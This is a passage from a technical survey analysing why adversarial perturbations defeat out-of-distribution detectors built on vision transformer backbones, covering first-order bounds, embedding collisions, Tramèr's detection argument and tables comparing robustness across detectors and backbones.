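For a small budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best by moving every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that its derivative indicates, as FGSM does. The largest possible change in the score is therefore about

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}|S(x+\delta)-S(x)|\;\approx\;\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

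Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive this formula for a classifier's loss, along with versions for other kinds of budget, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They point out that random noise does far less damage because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. An RGB image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all the derivatives had the same size, the attacker's effect would be about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) the typical effect of random noise of the same strength. This fits Inkawhich and colleagues' finding that random noise at 16/255 did little harm on CLIP.

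The chain rule splits the sum into two factors. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels, with one row per embedding coordinate. Let $\nabla g$ be the gradient of the detector with respect to the embedding, and $u$ the same gradient scaled to length one. Then

$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right| \;=\; \varepsilon\cdot\underbrace{\lVert J^\top u\rVert_1}_{\text{backbone}}\cdot\underbrace{\lVert\nabla g\rVert_2}_{\text{detector}}$$

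where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The backbone factor is how far the embedding can move in direction $u$ per unit of budget. The detector factor is how steeply the score changes in that direction. The two are not fully separate, because the detector determines $u$.

The size of $J$ or $\nabla g$ means little by itself. Multiplying all embeddings by ten makes $J$ ten times larger, but adjusting the detector to match makes $\nabla g$ ten times smaller and leaves every score the same. Gursoy and Mansard similarly warn that the boundary signal in their detector depends on the coordinates of the embedding, even when the classifier's output doesn't.

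Raw changes in score aren't comparable between detectors either. In two of Fort's examples, an attack lowers an image's plain Mahalanobis distance from about 2,800 to 600 and its relative distance from about 300 to −50. The plain distance falls six times as far, but it also has about six times as far to fall before it reaches the typical value for ID images. A fairer measure is the budget needed to reach the detector's threshold $\theta$:

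$$\varepsilon^*(x)\;\approx\;\frac{S(x)-\theta}{\lVert J^\top u\rVert_1\;\lVert\nabla g\rVert_2}$$

The clean AUROC does not limit the slope in the denominator, so a detector can have a large gap between ID and OOD scores and an even larger slope.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw a related effect in classifiers, though their networks were not vision transformers and they measured accuracy rather than OOD detection. When they continued training after the training loss had reached its minimum, test accuracy still improved slightly, but the gradients grew considerably and robustness fell sharply.

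### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates. The ID embeddings form a single Gaussian cloud with mean 0, a variance of 1 along the first axis and a variance of 0.01 along the second. An OOD image has the embedding (0, 0.5), so its squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$\frac{0^2}{1}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.01}=25$$

A threshold of 5.99 accepts 95% of ID images, so the detector clearly rejects this one. Suppose the attacker's budget is enough to move the embedding by 0.3 towards the mean. At (0, 0.2) the squared distance is 4, and the detector accepts the image. With a different backbone, the same budget might move the embedding by only 0.1, to (0, 0.4), where the squared distance is 16 and the detector still rejects the image. Both backbones give the unaltered image a score of 25, so the clean results do not distinguish them.

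In this example, the first-order estimate is more accurate for the smaller movement. The slope at (0, 0.5) is 2 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 100, so the estimated drop is 30 for a movement of 0.3 and 10 for a movement of 0.1. The actual drops are 21 and 9, because the slope decreases as the embedding approaches the mean.

Another OOD image, at (5, 0), has the same squared distance of 25. To get it accepted, an attacker must move its embedding by 2.55, compared with 0.255 for the image at (0, 0.5). So even with the same backbone and detector, two images with identical scores can differ tenfold in how far an attacker must move their embeddings. A small movement can remove most of the score in the directions where the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive.

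### When two images share an embedding

No detector can distinguish two images with the same embedding if the embedding is its only input. If the attacker finds a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget such that

$$f(x_{\text{OOD}}+\delta)=f(x_{\text{ID}})$$

then $g(f(x_{\text{OOD}}+\delta))=g(f(x_{\text{ID}}))$ for every possible $g$. MSP, the Mahalanobis distance, k-NN and any detector invented later would all give the altered image the score of the ID image. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is in use. This sets an upper limit on what a better detector can achieve. It may raise the budget that the attacker needs, but never beyond the budget at which the attacker can reach the embedding of an ID image that the detector accepts.

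Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, searched for such perturbations. Starting from one image, they used gradient descent to minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert f(x_0+\delta)-f(x_{\text{target}})\rVert^2$$

where $x_{\text{target}}$ is an image of something else. Their main backbone was the ViT-H image encoder of ImageBind, a model that builds on CLIP. They obtained nearly identical embeddings for every pair of images they tried. The altered images looked unchanged to the eye, and the authors had to multiply the pixel differences by 50 to make them visible in print. An unmodified classifier then labelled photographs of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. The procedure also worked from random noise and on other transformers, including BEiT, DeiT and Swin.

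*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports the same for medical images, where imperceptible changes can give an image the embedding of a very different one.

This is so easy partly because the attacker can adjust far more numbers than they need to match. ImageBind's encoder has 150,528 input values and 1,024 output values, a ratio of 147 to 1. Many different perturbations can therefore normally produce a given small displacement of the embedding, and the only question is how large they must be. Salman and colleagues describe the changes as unnoticeable but do not fix a maximum change per pixel, so their experiments don't show whether a budget of 1/255 is enough.

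The choice of detector can still matter when two embeddings are nearly identical. A small difference between them may hardly affect a score based on cosine similarity but considerably raise the Mahalanobis distance, as it did for Borji's unrecognisable images.

The limit applies to the detector's whole input, which may include more than one embedding. With an ensemble of two backbones, the attacker must match two embeddings with one perturbation. TriScore also processes a mirrored and a cropped copy of the image, and matching the original's embedding does not guarantee that the copies' embeddings match.

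Patch-based detectors also use much more information per image. Khan and Krawczyk's patch embeddings contain 393,216 numbers per image, so the attacker has only about 1.5 adjustable pixel values for each number to match. Copying every patch of a particular normal image would be hard, but the attacker doesn't need to, because the detector's memory ignores position. On MVTec-AD, Khan and Krawczyk show that a 20-step attack at 8/255 swaps the scores of normal and defective images when no defence is active.

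### How perturbations grow through the layers

A ViT applies its layers one after another, so its matrix of derivatives is a product of one matrix per layer:

$$J=J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_1$$

If every layer enlarged a perturbation by 50%, 12 layers would enlarge it about 130-fold and 24 layers about 17,000-fold. Real growth can be much smaller, because a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

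Salman and colleagues measured how fast the embedding changes, through all the layers combined, when the image changes by the same total amount in different directions. The directions their search found changed the embedding about 100 times as fast as random directions, and about 10,000 times as fast as directions chosen to leave the embedding unchanged. The backbone is therefore stable in most directions and extremely sensitive in a few, so a test with random noise would mostly measure its stability.

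Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed the growth from layer to layer. They took a ViT-Base with 12 layers, trained on ImageNet-1k, and 500 images from 100 classes. For each image they computed a perturbation that moved the final class token towards that of a randomly chosen target image. They then compared the clean and perturbed versions after every layer:

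| Layers | Class token, clean against perturbed | Patch embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Very similar | 80–100% have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 |
| 3–8 | Gradually less similar | Begin to diverge, especially in the MLP blocks |
| 9–11 | Sharp drop, and growing similarity to the target image | Diverge strongly, especially in the attention output |

These measurements support the idea that a perturbation starts small and grows through the network, but some of the pattern would appear in any case. The attack was designed to change the final class token, so a large difference at the end is guaranteed. The class token also starts out identical for every image, so it can't differ much in the first layers, however strong the attack is. The patch embeddings are better evidence because they differ between images from the start and still change little in layers 0 to 2.

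Islam and colleagues also reduced the activity of neurons that were important for the perturbed images but not for the clean ones. The ViT then classified up to 77.8% of perturbed images correctly without retraining, which suggests that those neurons help carry the perturbation through the network.

Khan and Krawczyk suspect that deeper or larger backbones are more vulnerable. The experiment doesn't show this, because Islam and colleagues used only one size of model for this analysis. They also limited the total size of the perturbation, not the change to each pixel.

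### Resolution

Fort's comparison of resolutions is a clean test of the first-order account because it keeps the backbone and detector fixed. The attack lowers the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance by 57 points when the attacker can change each pixel of the enlarged image separately, but by only 5 points when the attacker is limited to the original pixels.

The size of this effect is plausible. Each original pixel controls a block of about 144 enlarged pixels. If the derivatives within a block had independent random signs, changing the whole block together would have only about 12 times (the square root of 144) the effect of changing one enlarged pixel, while changing all 144 separately would have 144 times the effect. The restricted attacker would then change the score about a twelfth as much, as if the budget on the enlarged image were 1/3,060 instead of 1/255. Fort doesn't report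 the derivatives, so the true ratio could be quite different.

Larger images may also make the network more sensitive. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in a randomly initialised network, the sum of absolute derivatives over all inputs grows with the square root of the number of inputs. This happens because standard initialisation shrinks each weight only in proportion to the square root of that number. The proof covers common feed-forward networks, including convolutional ones, but not transformers. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training and weakened with stronger regularisation.

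Fort's two ViT-L/16 models give mixed evidence on this point. Under attack, the plain distance does better at 224 × 224 than at 384 × 384, as the theory suggests, but the relative distance does slightly worse.

### The plain and the relative Mahalanobis distance

These two detectors use the same embeddings, so the 30.5-point gap between them at 384 × 384 must come from $g$. The likely reason is the direction $u$ in the first-order formula. For the relative distance, $u$ stays within the 99 or fewer dimensions that separate the classes, while for the plain distance it can point anywhere in the 1,024-dimensional embedding space.

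The plain distance offers a great deal to exploit. Averaged over the training embeddings, the squared distance to an embedding's own class mean is exactly the number of dimensions:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\mu_{y_i})=\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\big)=D$$

For a ViT-Large, $D$ is 1,024, which matches the typical score of about 1,000 for CIFAR-100 images in Fort's experiment. Ordinary ID images get this score from small deviations that each add about one unit per direction. An attacker can shrink these deviations in an OOD image and bring its score below that of real ID images. This explains how Fort's airplane could end up with a score of 600, and how an attacked AUROC can fall below 50%.

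Having fewer relevant directions can also help the attacker, who then has fewer numbers to bring into the ID range. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the relative distance depends on at most nine combinations. This could explain why, when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked only OOD images at 8/255, the relative distance did worse than the plain distance with CIFAR-10 as ID but better with CIFAR-100. Other differences between the two tasks could also explain the reversal.

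### Detector choice as attacks get stronger

If detector choice matters only while the attacker can't fully control the embedding, detectors should differ most at intermediate attack strengths. The results on fine-tuned ViTs with CIFAR-100 as ID fit this. Fort's three detectors on ViT-L/16 are within 3.7 AUROC points of each other on clean images and 44.4 points apart at an attack strength of 1/255. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests at 8/255, the same three detectors are 23.2 points apart when only OOD images are attacked. When both ID and OOD images are attacked, they are 3.7 points apart, and the best of them has an AUROC of 3.7%.

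The transfer attacks of Inkawhich and colleagues show the same trend on a single frozen backbone, DINOv2 ViT-L/14. Here a higher AUROC means a more successful attack, and the last column is the difference between the two classifiers, both with MSP as the OOD score:

| Surrogate models | Accuracy, linear probe | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nearest neighbour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 70.3% | 88.0% | 46.2% | 41.8 |
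| Two CLIP models | 38.1% | 95.8% | 72.3% | 23.5 |
| Two CLIP models and SWAG | 30.6% | 97.2% | 78.2% | 19.0 |
| DINOv2 | 3.2% | 98.7% | 87.2% | 11.5 |
| Two CLIP models and DINOv2 | 2.5% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 9.6 |

The choice between the two detectors matters less the more the attack disrupts the embedding, as measured by the linear probe's accuracy. On a SWAG backbone the trend is similar but less regular, with differences of 18.0 points for the weakest attack and about 6 points for the two strongest. Some of the narrowing is unavoidable, because an AUROC can't go below 0% or above 100%. Even so, an operator facing a strong attack gains little by switching between these detectors.

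Attacks on the classifier are different, because the attacker follows the gradient of the classification loss $\mathcal{L}$ instead of the OOD score. In a single FGSM step, the score changes by about

$$\varepsilon\sum_i\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The terms can be positive or negative, so the score may rise, fall or stay the same. As a result, detectors on the same backbone can perform very differently. Under PGD on a ResNet-50, Lorenz and colleagues measured 0.1% for the energy detector and 99.95% for the Mahalanobis distance. The difference comes from how each score's gradient happens to align with the gradient of the loss. A favorable alignment no longer offers protection once the attacker also targets the score, as Borji did with the Mahalanobis distance.

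### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training acts on the backbone factor. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small budgets, training on a mix of clean images and images perturbed with FGSM has the same effect as a penalty on

$$\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The penalty restricts the embedding only in the direction that affects the classification loss, whereas FARE restricts it in every direction. The penalty's narrower restriction is consistent with the weak results of the Mahalanobis distance on ordinary adversarially trained classifiers.

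Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the gradients were much larger on test images than on training images. They suggest that away from the training data, networks return to the gradients they had at initialisation. If so, OOD images could be even less protected than ID test images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' results for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 are mixed. OOD images were slightly less protected than ID images with MSP, but better protected with the Mahalanobis distance.

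### Tramèr's argument: detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, argues that building a robust detector is hardly easier than building a robust classifier, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. He proves that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier for perturbations of half the size.

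A system that either labels an image or rejects it is robust at 8/255 on a photograph of a cat if it labels the clean photograph "cat" and, for every image within 8/255 of that photograph, either answers "cat" or rejects the image.

Now suppose that an attacker alters the photograph by at most 4/255. A new classifier handles the altered image as follows:

1. If the original system accepts the altered image, the classifier uses its label. This label must be "cat", since the image is within 8/255 of the clean photograph.
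2. If the system rejects it, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of the altered one for an image that the system accepts, and uses that label.

The search always succeeds, because the clean photograph is within 4/255 of the altered image and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 away from the clean photograph, so its label must also be "cat". The new classifier therefore labels the altered image correctly without rejecting anything.

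The proof requires only that distances obey the triangle inequality, as the usual measures of pixel change do. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at 4/255 can be turned into a detector robust at 8/255. That detector rejects more clean images, because it accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within 4/255 of it.

The search in the second step is far too slow to carry out with a neural network, so the proof doesn't produce a usable classifier. Tramèr's conclusion that strong claims about detectors are suspicious also assumes, without proof, that unlimited computing time during classification would not make robust classifiers much better. He argues that training data, not computation, seems to limit them, since adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 can withstand attacks on all of their training images but not on new ones.

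Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results would imply a classifier far more robust than any known in 2021. One of the 12 is the Mahalanobis detector from *A Simple Unified Framework*. Its results on CIFAR-10 imply at least 81% robust accuracy with rejection at 20/255, while the best robust classifier reached 59% at 10/255. Tramèr suggests that such results usually come from weak evaluation, since most of these detectors were tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade them. Borji's adaptive attack on the Mahalanobis distance supports this explanation.

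Results with mathematical guarantees agree with the argument much better, and they can't be due to weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, one method guarantees 39% accuracy without rejection for perturbations up to 4/255, and another guarantees 37% with rejection for perturbations up to 8/255.

### Does the argument apply to natural OOD images?

Tramèr's proof concerns altered images that have a correct label. A photograph of a toaster has no correct label in a system for airplanes, trains, dogs and cats, so a detector's resistance to OOD→ID attacks doesn't imply that a classifier can tell attacked dogs from attacked cats. Claims about OOD→ID attacks therefore can't be checked directly against the record results for robust classification.

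The same construction applies to the decision between ID and OOD. Suppose a detector accepts every clean ID image and rejects every image within 8/255 of an OOD image. Given an image altered by at most 4/255, a second detector searches within 4/255 of it and answers "ID" if it finds any image the first detector accepts, and "OOD" otherwise. If the original was ID, the search finds the original, so the answer is "ID". If the original was OOD, every image in the search range is within 8/255 of it, so the first detector rejects them all and the answer is "OOD". A detector fully protected against OOD→ID attacks at one budget can therefore be turned into one protected against both OOD→ID and ID→OOD attacks at half that budget, although the search is again impractically slow.

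This makes strong claims about OOD→ID attacks harder to believe, but they can't be checked against a long record of well-tested results, as claims about robust classification can. The argument also requires error rates at a fixed threshold, and most studies of attacked OOD detectors report only an AUROC. Tramèr left out adversarial-example detectors that report only an AUROC for this reason.

### The cases side by side

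The table below gives the spread in attacked AUROC, in percentage points, between detectors on one backbone and between backbones under one detector. A dagger (†) marks a comparison that is not like for like, and the last column gives the reason. Only spreads within a row are comparable, because the rows differ in datasets and attack methods, and some AUROCs compare attacked ID images with clean ones.

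When backbones differ only in robust training, the spread between them ranges from 13.1 to 66.4 points. The one clean comparison of ordinary backbones under a direct attack on the OOD score shows a difference of about one point, but it involves two closely related ViTs, so it doesn't show that ordinary backbones are equally robust in general.

| Case | Threat | Budget | Between detectors | Between backbones | What else differs |
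|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT-L/16, 384 × 384 pixels | OOD→ID, white-box | 1/255 | 44.4 | – | |
| Fine-tuned ViT-L/16 and hybrid, 224 × 224 pixels | OOD→ID, white-box | 1/255 | 13.6–13.7 | 1.2–1.3 | |
| Fine-tuned ViT-L/16, 32 × 32 pixels | OOD→ID, white-box | 1/255 | 3.0 | – | |
| Fine-tuned ViT, CIFAR-100 as ID | OOD→ID, white-box | 8/255 | 23.2 | – | |
| Fine-tuned ViT, CIFAR-100 as ID | Both directions, white-box | 8/255 | 3.7 | – | |
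| Six frozen CLIP ViTs, OxfordPets | ID→OOD, white-box, detector unknown | 16/255 | – | 5.8 | |
| Frozen DINOv2 and SWAG, OxfordPets | ID→OOD, transfer from two CLIP models | 16/255 | 7.0–23.5† | 2.3–18.8† | The classifier changes with the score; the surrogates may resemble one target more |
| Defended DINOv2, three sizes, MVTec-AD | Both directions, white-box | 8/255 | – | 8.2† | Each size has its own correction network |
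| ResNet-50, energy and Mahalanobis | Classifier attack (PGD) | 4/255 | 99.9 | – | |
| ViT-B/16 and three other ImageNet classifiers, eight detectors | Classifier attacks, mean of ten | mostly 4/255 | 8.2 (ViT-B/16) | 3.0–15.7† | The classifiers also differ in accuracy |
| ResNet-18, ordinary and robust pretraining, CIFAR-100 | Both directions, white-box | 4/255 | 9.7 (robust) | 62.9 (k-NN) | |
| Ordinary and adversarially trained classifier, Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Both directions, white-box | 8/255 | – | 13.1 | |
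| ATD on ordinary and robust features, CIFAR-10 as ID | Both directions, white-box | 8/255 | 18.2† | 66.4 | The two detectors are one design, trained with and without perturbations |
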